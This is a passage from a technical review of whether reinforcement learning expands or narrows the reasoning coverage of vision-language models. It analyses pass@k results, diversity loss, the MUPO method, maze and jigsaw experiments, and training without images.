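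Yue and colleagues trained a text model with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. With more training, it became clearer that the model could solve a narrower range of problems.

| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
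| 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and reduced coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy on those problems by 3.2 points and reduced coverage by 4.4 points, while accuracy on the training problems kept climbing. This agrees with Chen, Zheng and colleagues' account of overtraining. It also means that a comparison on visual tasks at one checkpoint gives little evidence about whether a shorter run would have lost any coverage.

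Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same problems. All six more than doubled pass@1 on the test problems, but pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three of the six slightly above the base model's 69.1%. These results are better evidence that training added little coverage than that it always removes some.

In the last supporting test, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its own base model along the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that imitation can add reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning cannot. However, the distilled model learned from a strong teacher's worked solutions, so the comparison partly reflects the different information available to each method. In a more controlled experiment, Yang trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter text model and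 tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the supervised fine-tuned version stayed ahead throughout.

Yue and colleagues say on their project page that they do not rule out a different outcome with larger models and more training data. They later reported in a conference talk that the pattern held in a preliminary test on Magistral-medium, a reasoning model near the frontier in mid-2025. That test does not settle the question for images.

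### Trained models that repeat themselves

If training narrows coverage, a likely reason is that the model settles on fewer approaches to a problem. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for this in vision-language models by comparing four publicly released trained models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models. VLAA-Thinker and LMM-R1 have 3 billion parameters, and Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision have 7 billion. Each model had one, two or four attempts at questions from MathVerse, LogicVista, WeMath and HallusionBench. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models gained much more from extra attempts and overtook them.

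The numbers for 7-billion-parameter models come from a wider evaluation in the same study. The single attempt uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and the four attempts use a temperature of 1. The mathematics columns show averages over six benchmarks. MUPO-Thinker is the model Tian and colleagues trained with their own remedy.

| Model | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, four attempts | HallusionBench, one attempt | HallusionBench, four attempts |
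|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 40.1% | 56.5% | 50.0% | 65.6% |
| R1-OneVision | 46.1% | 50.7% | 52.5% | 57.6% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 47.2% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 56.9% |
| Vision-R1 | 49.1% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| MUPO-Thinker | 51.6% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 63.6% |

With four attempts instead of one, the base model's mathematics score rises by 16.4 points and Vision-R1's by only 3.7, evidently because Vision-R1 gives much the same answer each time. MathVerse is an exception to the base model's lead with four attempts, as Vision-R1 scores 56.1% there and the base model 55.2%. The lead is narrower at 3 billion parameters, where the base model reaches 47.0% on mathematics with four attempts and LMM-R1 reaches 45.5%.

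Four attempts are too few to show that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds on a problem 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row. Even 64 attempts can be too few. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that its text model solved four AIME problems that the base model had failed in 64 samples. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling, the base model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. The crossings in the study by Tian and colleagues therefore show that trained models vary their answers less, but not that they have lost solutions.

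Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions make the base model's lead harder to interpret, because varied guesses gain more from extra attempts than a repeated guess does. With four options and four attempts, random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, while a single repeated guess is right 25% of the time. If the base model varied its guesses and the trained model repeated one on just 9% of the questions, that would account for the whole 3.7-point gap between Qwen2.5-VL and Vision-R1 on mathematics. On HallusionBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about misleading images, the same difference in guessing on 15% of the questions would account for the 6.6-point gap. More than half of MathVista's questions are also multiple-choice.

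Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision were trained from Qwen2.5-VL in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Comparing them with Qwen2.5-VL therefore measures the combined effect of both stages, and part of the lost variety may come from the supervised stage.

### How quickly the variety disappears

Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by running GRPO themselves, directly on Qwen2.5-VL at both sizes. They trained on ViRL39K, a broad collection of visual reasoning problems. At each step they generated ten responses per validation question and used a text-embedding model to convert the reasoning in each response into a vector. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between pairs of these vectors, which is zero when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

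Diversity fell sharply within the first 20 steps, when the model had seen only a small part of the data, and stayed low. Tian and colleagues infer that GRPO narrows the model to a few strategies early and refines them for most of the run. They also found that the base model was more likely to answer a question correctly at least once in four attempts when its responses to that question were more varied.

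Text embeddings reflect wording and layout as well as strategy. Early in training, a model also learns a standard way of presenting its work, and ten responses that share a template will have similar embeddings even if they solve the problem differently. Some of the drop in diversity could therefore be a change of style. The link between diversity and success could also come from guessing, since four varied guesses are more likely to include a right answer.

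The study's examples are better evidence that strategies disappear. On a geometry problem, Vision-R1 set up equations in every sampled response and made errors solving them, while the base model sometimes took a simpler route and verified an answer. When asked to count many objects, Vision-R1 went through them one by one, but the base model sometimes used elimination and reached the answer in far fewer steps. Tian and colleagues chose these cases because the trained model failed them, so the examples show how narrowing can cause failure but not how often it does.

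### Rewarding different strategies separately

The proposed remedy, Multi-Group Policy Optimization (MUPO), changes which responses GRPO compares with each other. The model writes 15 responses to each question, and a clustering algorithm uses their embeddings to sort them into three groups. Each group has at least three responses and is meant to represent one strategy. MUPO then calculates advantages within each group, whereas GRPO would calculate them across all 15 responses.

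Suppose a model gives 15 responses to a question. Nine use equations, and six of those are correct. Three use elimination, and one of those is correct. The other three check candidate answers, and none is correct. If the reward depends only on correctness, the advantages are as follows.

| Strategy | Correct responses | GRPO: sum of advantages | MUPO: each correct response | MUPO: each wrong response |
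|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 6 of 9 | +3.61 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Elimination | 1 of 3 | −0.80 | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| Checking candidates | 0 of 3 | −2.81 | none | 0 |

GRPO pushes the model towards equations and away from elimination, even though elimination worked once. Under MUPO, the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the update favours the successful elimination attempt over the failed ones without penalising elimination overall. MUPO also gives small groups extra weight. With the standard settings, the elimination group as a whole counts three times as much as the equation group. The strategy that never succeeded gets no signal from correctness, so this part of MUPO protects rare successes but cannot produce a first one.

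MUPO adds a second reward, a bonus for correct responses that is proportional to their average distance from the responses in the other groups. Wrong responses earn no bonus, so the model is not rewarded for strange but useless answers. The weight of the bonus falls from 0.4 to 0.1 during training, so the model explores more at first and concentrates on accuracy later. When every response in a group is correct and properly formatted, only the bonus separates their rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even small differences in distance. The update would then favour unusual wording over ordinary wording, even when the strategy is the same.

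With four attempts, MUPO-Thinker scores 6.0 points above Vision-R1 on mathematics and 2.3 points above the base model. It beats the base model on four of the six mathematics benchmarks but trails it on MathVision (39.7% against 41.6%) and WeMath (48.6% against 50.1%). It also trails on HallusionBench, although the base model may benefit there from changing its answers between attempts. MUPO thus recovers most of the variety that other trained models lack without losing single-attempt accuracy, but its lead at four attempts does not show that it solves problems the base model could not solve with more attempts.

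The cleanest test of MUPO varies the number of groups while keeping the data fixed. With one group, where MUPO reduces to ordinary GRPO, average single-attempt accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.9%. It rose to 54.3% with two groups and 55.4% with three, then fell slightly with more. Maintaining several strategies therefore seems to help the model find better ones, although the test cannot separate the effects of grouping and the diversity bonus.

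One of the study's own examples is a reason to be cautious about what "better" means. The task is to choose the height of a building in a photograph from 10, 15, 20 or 25 metres. Vision-R1 adds up estimated floor heights, gets 11.5 metres, allows for gaps between floors and wrongly picks 15. MUPO-Thinker uses an assumed height of about nine metres for a nearby telegraph pole, estimates that the building is at least twice as high and correctly picks 20. Its strategy is different and arguably cleverer, but an estimate of "at least 18 metres" is as consistent with 25 as with 20.

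Some lost coverage may also be recoverable without retraining. *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay* (2025) describes a method that alters a trained model's internal activations while it answers. It raised pass@k for all four trained models tested on MathVista and a small version of MathVision, with gains of 5 points at 16 attempts. Since the weights did not change, the trained models must have retained the ability to produce some answers that ordinary sampling rarely reached. This suggests that narrowing is at least partly a change in which abilities the model uses.

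### Medical images

*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to medical scans and photographs. It turns twelve classification tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, into multiple-choice questions. It compares the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with OctoMed, which had undergone medical supervised fine-tuning, and QoQ-Med, which was trained with reinforcement learning on medical data. Each model had up to 16 attempts. OctoMed had higher pass@k than the base model across the tasks, while QoQ-Med's was often lower.

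QoQ-Med did not reliably improve single-attempt accuracy either. It beat the base model on five tasks and trailed it on seven. On pathology slides its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 26.5% for the base model, but on one set of abdominal organ images it was 10.9%, compared with 14.4%. These results mainly show poor transfer from one medical training set to other tasks.

The small number of answer options also makes it hard to infer the limits of a model's reasoning from pass@k. Random guessing gives at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 78% of the time on the organ task, which has 11 classes, and 88% of the time on the blood-cell task, which has eight. The base model's single-attempt accuracy on blood cells was 13.2%, barely above the 12.5% expected from chance. A drop in pass@16 on such tasks may only mean that the model now repeats the same guess.

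Guessing cannot explain the improvement from supervised fine-tuning, since OctoMed's single-attempt accuracy on blood cells was 76.0%. But the improvement need not be new visual ability. A simple linear classifier that Jeddi and colleagues trained on the base model's image features identified the cells correctly 96.2% of the time. The base model's encoder already captured the differences between the cells, and fine-tuning apparently taught the model to match them to the right labels.

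Jeddi and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning themselves on three of the tasks, starting once from the base model and once from OctoMed. This is a better test because it compares each trained model with its exact starting point. Single-attempt accuracy rose on the training task and often on closely related ones, such as other views of the same organs. When the test images came from a different kind of imaging, accuracy barely changed and pass@16 sometimes fell slightly, especially in runs from the base model.

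## Evidence of success where the base model never succeeds

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add solutions to visual problems comes from mazes. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2026) used a set-up they call Ariadne to train vision-language models to find paths through pictures of mazes. On mazes with a five-step solution, the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, never succeeded in 1,024 attempts per maze. After training, it solved each of those mazes within 128 attempts.

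Shen and colleagues chose mazes because they suspect that experiments on mathematics are biased towards finding reweighting. Pretraining data contain a lot of mathematics, so a base model can probably already reach most solutions. The data contain far less that resembles planning a path through an image.

### Mazes of increasing length

Each picture shows a grid with black walls, a green starting cell and a red goal. The model writes out its reasoning and then a list of moves (up, down, left or right). The list counts as correct only if it matches the stored path exactly. Difficulty depends on the path's length and number of turns. Shen and colleagues trained on 4,700 mazes with paths of one to five steps and at most two turns, then tested on new mazes with up to ten steps and four turns.

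They chose the training lengths unevenly, drawing a path of s steps with probability proportional to

1 − exp(−(s − 3)²/8)

The training set is weighted towards the easiest and hardest mazes. One-step and five-step mazes each make up 38.5% of it, two-step and four-step mazes each make up 11.5%, and there are no three-step mazes if the formula is taken literally. That may be why the trained model did slightly better on four-step mazes than on three-step ones.

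| Steps | Base, k = 1 | Trained, k = 1 | Base, k = 64 | Trained, k = 64 | Base, k = 1,024 | Trained, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 74.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 61.1% | 41.2% | 100% | 69.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 27.9% | 16.9% | 100% | 32.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 29.9% | 9.0% | 100% | 17.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 22.7% | 0% | 41.0% |
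| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 14.0% |
| 8 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained model matches or beats the base model at every path length and budget, so these curves never cross. It solves some six-step and seven-step mazes even though it was trained only on shorter paths, but it fails at eight steps.

An earlier project page, *Ariadne*, put the base model's limit at three steps because the model scored zero there in eight attempts per maze. With 1,024 attempts per maze, it solved 32% of three-step mazes. The zero at five steps is much more reliable. Shen and colleagues do not say how many mazes they tested at each length, but the scores at 1,024 attempts are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 mazes per length. If so, the base model failed all 102,400 attempts at five-step mazes, and its average success rate on them is below 0.003% at 95% confidence.

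### What random guessing would achieve

A success rate that low is worse than chance. Shen and colleagues report no chance baseline, so the calculation that follows is not theirs.

A guesser that knows how many steps the path has but cannot see the maze has four choices for the first move and, if it never reverses, three for each later move. It finds a path of L steps once in 4 × 3^(L−1) tries on average, or once in 324 for five steps. If it must also guess the length, choosing uniformly from one to ten, each try is ten times less likely to succeed.

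| Steps | One attempt, length known | 1,024 attempts, length known | 1,024 attempts, length guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.9% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 96% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.10% | 65% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 11% | 1.2% |

On one-step mazes, the base model performs almost the same as the guesser that knows the length. It succeeds in 26.3% of single attempts and solves 70.2% of mazes at least once in four attempts, compared with 25% and 68.4% for the guesser. On longer mazes it falls behind. There are only 12 possible two-step paths, so the guesser would solve nearly all two-step mazes within 64 attempts, yet the base model still fails on 31% of them after 1,024 attempts. Doubling the number of attempts from 512 to 1,024 raised its coverage by only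 0.2 points.

A model that fails this consistently must be repeating some kind of wrong answer. It might usually write too few moves or use certain directions too often. Random guesses with the right number of moves would have solved 96% of the five-step mazes, so the model's score of zero on them reflects a systematic habit and cannot by itself prove that an ability is missing. Shen and colleagues infer from the zero that valid paths are effectively absent from what the base model can produce. That may be true of its usual output, but the score doesn't show how much the model would need to learn to produce valid paths.

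The trained model does better than chance on each attempt. It succeeds 7.6% of the time at five steps, about 25 times as often as the guesser, and 0.5% of the time at six steps, against the guesser's 0.1%. Yet within 1,024 attempts it solves only 41% of six-step mazes and 14% of seven-step mazes, while the guesser would solve 65% and 30%. This can happen because the guesser has the same small chance on every maze, while the trained model's successes are concentrated on some of them. The share of six-step mazes the trained model solves hardly grows after 512 attempts, which suggests that it succeeds roughly 1.2% of the time on each of about four mazes in ten and almost never on the rest.

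If the path's length must be guessed too, the trained model also beats guessing on coverage, with 41% against 10% at six steps and 14% against 3.5% at seven. The base model looks less unusual too, because its single-attempt scores at two to four steps are then slightly above chance. But it still scores zero at five steps, well below the 27% that guessing would give. Which comparison is fairer depends on how well a model can judge a path's length from the picture, which nobody has measured here.

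Neither guesser uses the image, so beating them is a low bar. A stronger guesser would know where the start and goal are but ignore the walls. If the goal lies three cells to the right and two cells up, and the path runs directly towards it, there are ten possible orders for the five moves. Picking one at random succeeds 10% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model does at five steps. Training may therefore have taught the model mainly to locate the goal and head towards it. That would be a useful visual skill, but a simpler one than tracing a route between walls. Mazes whose solutions first lead away from the goal would help distinguish the two skills.

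### The missing control

The prompt requires moves in a special notation, and part of the training reward is for using the required format. Training could therefore have raised the model's success rate above zero partly by changing how it answers. This would be a stronger form of the formatting problem that Chen, Zheng and colleagues found in text mathematics.

A simple control would teach the base model only the answer format and then sample it another 1,024 times. The training examples could be random sequences of legal moves, varied in length and paired with mazes they do not solve. If this model behaved like one of the blind guessers, it would solve between 27% and 96% of the five-step mazes without learning anything about mazes. The trained model's coverage at five steps would then be weak evidence of a new ability, although its 7.6% success rate per attempt would still need explaining.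 If the control model still scored zero, the case for a new ability would be much stronger.

Shen and colleagues trained a control model by supervised fine-tuning on the same mazes, but they report its results only on maps, not on mazes. It is therefore unknown whether supervised fine-tuning would have extended the base model's coverage just as far.

### Credit for unfinished mazes

The experiment also differs from ordinary RLVR in its reward. Shen and colleagues give credit for every correct move at the start of an answer, up to the first mistake. If the correct path has n moves and an incorrect answer gets the first j of them right, the reward is

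0.2 × n × m for a complete path, and 0.1 × j × m′ for an incorrect answer

where m and m′ are multipliers that grow with the number of turns in the whole path and in the correct opening. Leaving the multipliers aside, a solved five-step maze earns 1.0 and an answer with three correct opening moves earns 0.3.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a five-step maze and never reaches the goal. Five answers start with a wrong move, two get one move right, and one gets two right. A right-or-wrong reward would give no signal, but with partial credit the rewards are five 0s, two 0.1s and one 0.2, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.071. GRPO then gives the best answer an advantage of +2.12, the two next best +0.71 each, and the other five −0.71 each, so the model can learn from mazes it has never finished.

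This reward also gives much more information about the solution. With only right-or-wrong feedback on the whole path, a guesser needs 324 tries on average to find a five-step path. With feedback on each move, it needs at most 16, four to find the first move and three for each later one. So the result does not directly contradict Yue and colleagues, whose training rewarded only correct final answers.

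Experiments on text suggest that partial credit can make this much difference. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it solved in 3.9% of attempts. A right-or-wrong reward raised its success rate to 10.2%, while a reward for each of five steps in the solution raised it to 92.2%. They tested the model on the same problem, so the results show what a reward can reinforce but not whether the gains transfer to other problems. Partial credit was not enough when they first trained the model to avoid the correct answer. Its success rate fell to zero and stayed there under both rewards, even though the model learned to complete some of the steps.

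Partial credit can also help when it is used only early in training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training on programming tasks that a base model never solved. Programs first earned a reward for each test they passed, and later only if they passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the share rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

A similar contrast appears in models that generate video. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 steps of training with a right-or-wrong reward raised the success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle that involves connecting coloured dots, the success rate was 2.4% before training and 2.5% after it.

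But Shen and colleagues do not report a run with a right-or-wrong reward, so their experiment does not show that partial credit was necessary. Their training set also contained many easy mazes. At the base model's 26.3% success rate, 91% of groups on one-step mazes would contain both correct and incorrect answers, which is enough for ordinary GRPO to learn from. The model could have applied what it learned on these mazes to longer paths. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports this effect in text models. When the researchers mixed easier examples into the training data, the models learned a task they had never solved before.

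Another maze experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggests that a right-or-wrong reward might have worked poorly in Ariadne. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used grids of four by four to six by six cells. Apart from correct formatting, they rewarded only complete paths that crossed no walls. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model tended to collapse. When they first fine-tuned the model on 8,000 worked examples, reinforcement learning brought it to 100% on the training mazes. The worked examples seem to have given reinforcement learning a starting point, as partial credit and easy mazes did in Ariadne. The comparison is loose, though, because formatting made up 90% of the reward here and the mazes were different.

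The failure at eight steps also fits results from controlled experiments on text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds gains at pass@128 only when pretraining has not already covered the task heavily and the training problems lie just beyond what the model can reliably do. Ariadne's mazes plausibly meet both conditions. Pretraining may already have covered Geometry3K's problems heavily, which could explain why Yue and colleagues saw no gain in coverage on visual mathematics.

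### From mazes to maps

Shen and colleagues also tested the maze-trained model on two sets of real maps without further training. MapBench tests route-finding on maps of places such as parks, shopping malls and campuses. It scores a route by its length relative to the shortest one, so lower is better and 1.0 is ideal. ReasonMap tests journey planning on public transport maps. The control model started from the same point and trained on the same mazes, but with supervised fine-tuning.

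| Test | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapBench, mean of nine settings (lower is better) | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.44 |
| MapBench, trails | 2.29 | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| MapBench, Google Maps | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| MapBench, urban areas | 1.93 | 1.94 | 1.91 |
| ReasonMap, accuracy on short questions | 13.3% | 15.4% | 14.5% |
| ReasonMap, accuracy on long questions | 6.0% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
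| ReasonMap, map score on short questions | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.67 |
| ReasonMap, map score on long questions | 4.51 | 3.71 | 5.15 |

On MapBench, reinforcement learning gave the best score in all nine settings. Supervised fine-tuning beat the base model in six of them, but usually by much less than reinforcement learning did, so exposure to the mazes alone does not explain the improvement. The gains were largest on trails and in national parks, where paths branch irregularly, and close to zero in urban areas and malls.

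The ReasonMap results are more mixed. On short questions, the fine-tuned control did best on both measures, and the reinforcement-trained model's map score was slightly below the base model's. On long questions, reinforcement learning improved results, while fine-tuning worsened them. Reinforcement learning also increased the average answer length on long questions from 61 tokens to 121, while the control's answers shrank to 50. Some of the difference may come from a habit of working through more steps before answering rather than from better map reading.

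These tests support the idea that training produced a transferable skill, but they do not extend the coverage result, because the base model already has some success on both map benchmarks and Shen and colleagues did not measure what it could solve there with many attempts. They repeated the map tests, without a fine-tuned control, on three other Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. All three improved in every MapBench setting and on both kinds of ReasonMap question.

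### Jigsaw puzzles

Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on jigsaws made by cutting images into nine tiles. It scored 0% before training and 75.6% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible arrangements, so even 1,024 random guesses would solve a puzzle only 0.3% of the time. The trained model must therefore have learned to match the tiles, and guessing cannot have inflated the base model's score. However, that score allows only one attempt per puzzle, so the base model might solve some puzzles if given more attempts. Du and colleagues also do not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

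In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement learning alone on a much easier puzzle. They cut a photograph into two pieces, shuffled them, and asked the model how the pieces were originally positioned relative to each other. The question had two possible answers, and the reward depended only on the answer and its format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.4% before training, no better than chance, and 97.8% afterward.

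Pass@k would not show this gain at all on the two-piece puzzle, because a base model that guesses at random would appear to solve almost every puzzle within ten attempts. In the maze experiment, by contrast, low pass@k may exaggerate the base model's lack of ability. A single-attempt score far above chance on new images is better evidence for this kind of skill.

The skill was narrow, however. Training on two-piece puzzles raised accuracy from 48.7% to 61.7% on puzzles with three pieces in a row, but only from 50.6% to 54.8% on those with four. On two-by-two puzzles, where chance is 12.5%, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 15.2%. The skill also does not seem to depend on written reasoning, since a version trained to answer directly reached 98.9%. As the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose, GPT-4.1 rated its written reasoning as less and less consistent with its final answers. Wang and colleagues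 thus provide good evidence that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards can make a visual judgement reliable when it was previously at chance, but little evidence that they produce new chains of thought.

### Combining skills learned separately

Training might also let a model combine skills it already has. Longer mazes are a weak test of this because they mostly require more of the same steps. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. They studied Countdown, a text puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped with longer lists of numbers and with arrangements of operations not seen in training, although some arrangements remained difficult.

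*Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test for images. In one training task, the model calculates the areas of coloured shapes with labelled dimensions. In the other, it gives the position of the shape closest to a given target on a grid. In the combined test, the model must find the target's nearest neighbour and then calculate the total area of the two shapes. Training included 4,000 examples for each skill but none of the combined task.

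| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Combined task, images | Combined task, text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.2% | 81.2% |

In the text version, a written description replaces the picture, and the model also trained on text versions of the two skills. In both versions, reinforcement learning made the model better at combining the skills, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. The 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with its scores rising from 5.8% to 17.4% on images and from 49.4% to 93.0% on text.

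The image score is still lower than the separate skills would allow. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 74.6% of area questions and 83.2% of position questions correctly. If errors on the two were independent and combining the skills added no difficulty, it would solve about 62% of the combined questions. It solved half that many, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in using the skills together.

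Li and colleagues improved the result by having the model describe the image before reasoning and by rewarding correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape or the distance between two. The description alone raised the area score to 87.4% but lowered the combined score to 28.0%. The intermediate rewards alone raised the combined score to 39.6%, and both changes together raised it to 52.8%. With both changes, the scores on the separate skills were 73.8% and 88.4%, close to those from ordinary reinforcement learning, so the main improvement was in combining the skills. As in the mazes, the largest gains came with a reward that checked more than the final answer.

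The improvement also carried over to altered questions. When the combined task asked for the area of the target or of the shape farthest from it, whichever was larger, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 40.4%, the improved method 52.8% and supervised fine-tuning 2.8%. A model that had only memorised the original procedures would probably have failed.

Still, the base model already answered 13% of the combined image questions correctly in one attempt, and Li and colleagues did not sample it repeatedly. Training made the right combination more common without targeting it directly, but the study does not show that the combination was absent before.

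That starting ability may matter. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds, in text experiments with chains of small algebra problems, that reinforcement learning extended chaining to longer problems only if supervised fine-tuning had already included two-part examples. Without them, training on longer chains brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds, on text problems about data structures, that models did not learn to combine skills by practising them separately and needed combined problems in training. Qwen2.5-VL did improve after practising the skills separately, perhaps because it could already combine them some of the time.

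## Whether the gains are learned from the images

Pass@k counts correct answers however the model found them, so it cannot show whether training improved the model's use of images. A model may solve more geometry problems because it reads the figures better or because it handles the equations better afterward. Either improvement can raise single-attempt accuracy, and can also let the model solve problems that the base model never solved.

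To find out whether a model learned anything from its training images, researchers have to train it without images and then test it with them, a procedure known as blind training. Removing images only at test time is not enough, because a collapse in accuracy shows that the model needs images to answer, but it may have needed them just as much before training.

### Training without images

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, varied the image independently in training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,288 Geometry3K problems for 100 steps of GRPO, with three runs per condition. Depending on the condition, each training question came with its real image, a caption in place of the image, no image, or a plain grey canvas. The same 3B model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. They tested every model on 601 other Geometry3K problems, with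 and without the images. Before training, the model answered 17.5% of these correctly with the image, 9.0% with a grey canvas and 6.8% with no image.

| Input during training | Accuracy with real test images | Gain in points | Share of the real-image gain | Gain with no test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 41.3% | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Caption | 34.6% | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| No image | 31.2% | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
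| Grey canvas | 29.9% | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

More than half of the improvement therefore needed no real training images. The share was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose from 23.5% to 48.3% after training on real images and to 42.8% after training on grey canvases. Training on grey canvases thus recovered 78% of the gain (95% confidence interval 64% to 92%), based on one run of each kind.

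Learning to give answers in a form the checker can extract does not explain the blind gains. On the 497 problems where the untrained 3-billion-parameter model already did this, blind training still produced 51% to 54% of the gain from training with real images.

The last column of the table shows that models trained without images improved much more when tested with images than when tested without them. This makes sense if a correct answer requires both reading the figure and solving the problem that results. Suppose a model reads a figure correctly 60% of the time and solves 30% of the problems whose figures it has read correctly, for an overall success rate of 18%. If training without images raises its solving rate to 50%, the overall rate becomes 30%, even though it reads figures no better than before. Without the figure, it fails on nearly every problem that needs one, both before and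 after training.

Blind training can work only if the model sometimes earns a reward without the image. With a grey canvas, the model succeeds 9.0% of the time. At that rate, up to 38% of groups of five answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones, which is enough for GRPO to learn from.

Many visual benchmarks offer more opportunity than that. Ye and colleagues measured how much of a model's accuracy survives without images, after allowing for guessing:

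retention = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

On MathVerse's multiple-choice questions, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 46.5% with images and 39.4% without them. Chance is 26.0%, so the model kept about 66% of its above-chance accuracy without the images. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it kept only 27%. If we compared raw accuracy instead, the two benchmarks would look almost equally dependent on images.

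### Other blind runs

*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with three training sets. MMR1-V0 is a mixture of visual mathematics problems, and CLEVR consists of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The table shows the gains in average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks, with the images included in every test.

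| Training set | Model size | Gain with real training images | Gain with blank training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 3 billion | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Geometry3K | 7 billion | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| MMR1-V0 | 3 billion | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| MMR1-V0 | 7 billion | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| CLEVR | 3 billion | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| CLEVR | 7 billion | 1.0 | 1.5 |

On Geometry3K, training with blank images produced about half of the gain from real images at 3 billion parameters and 86% at 7 billion, close to the shares that Ye and colleagues found. Training with the wrong image for each question raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 3.3 points, slightly more than training with the correct images did. Differences of a point or less between individual runs may be noise, but the correct images gave no clear advantage at 7 billion parameters.

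The gains from ordinary training also appeared mainly where the question's text carried most of the information. MathVerse presents each problem in several versions that progressively move content from the text to the figure. After ordinary training on Geometry3K, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 points on the version with the most text, but only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two versions that rely most on the figure.

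Physics problems show a similar pattern. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 1,000 problems in four forms. Level 1 is pure text, level 2 moves the structure of the physical system into a diagram, level 3 also moves the labels and quantities, and level 4 turns the entire problem into one image. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other physics problems, filtered to keep those that need an image, then repeated the training with black images in place of the originals.

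| Training | Level 1 (text only) | Level 4 (image only) | Level 4 as a share of level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 65% |
| Real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 59% |
| Black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 62% |

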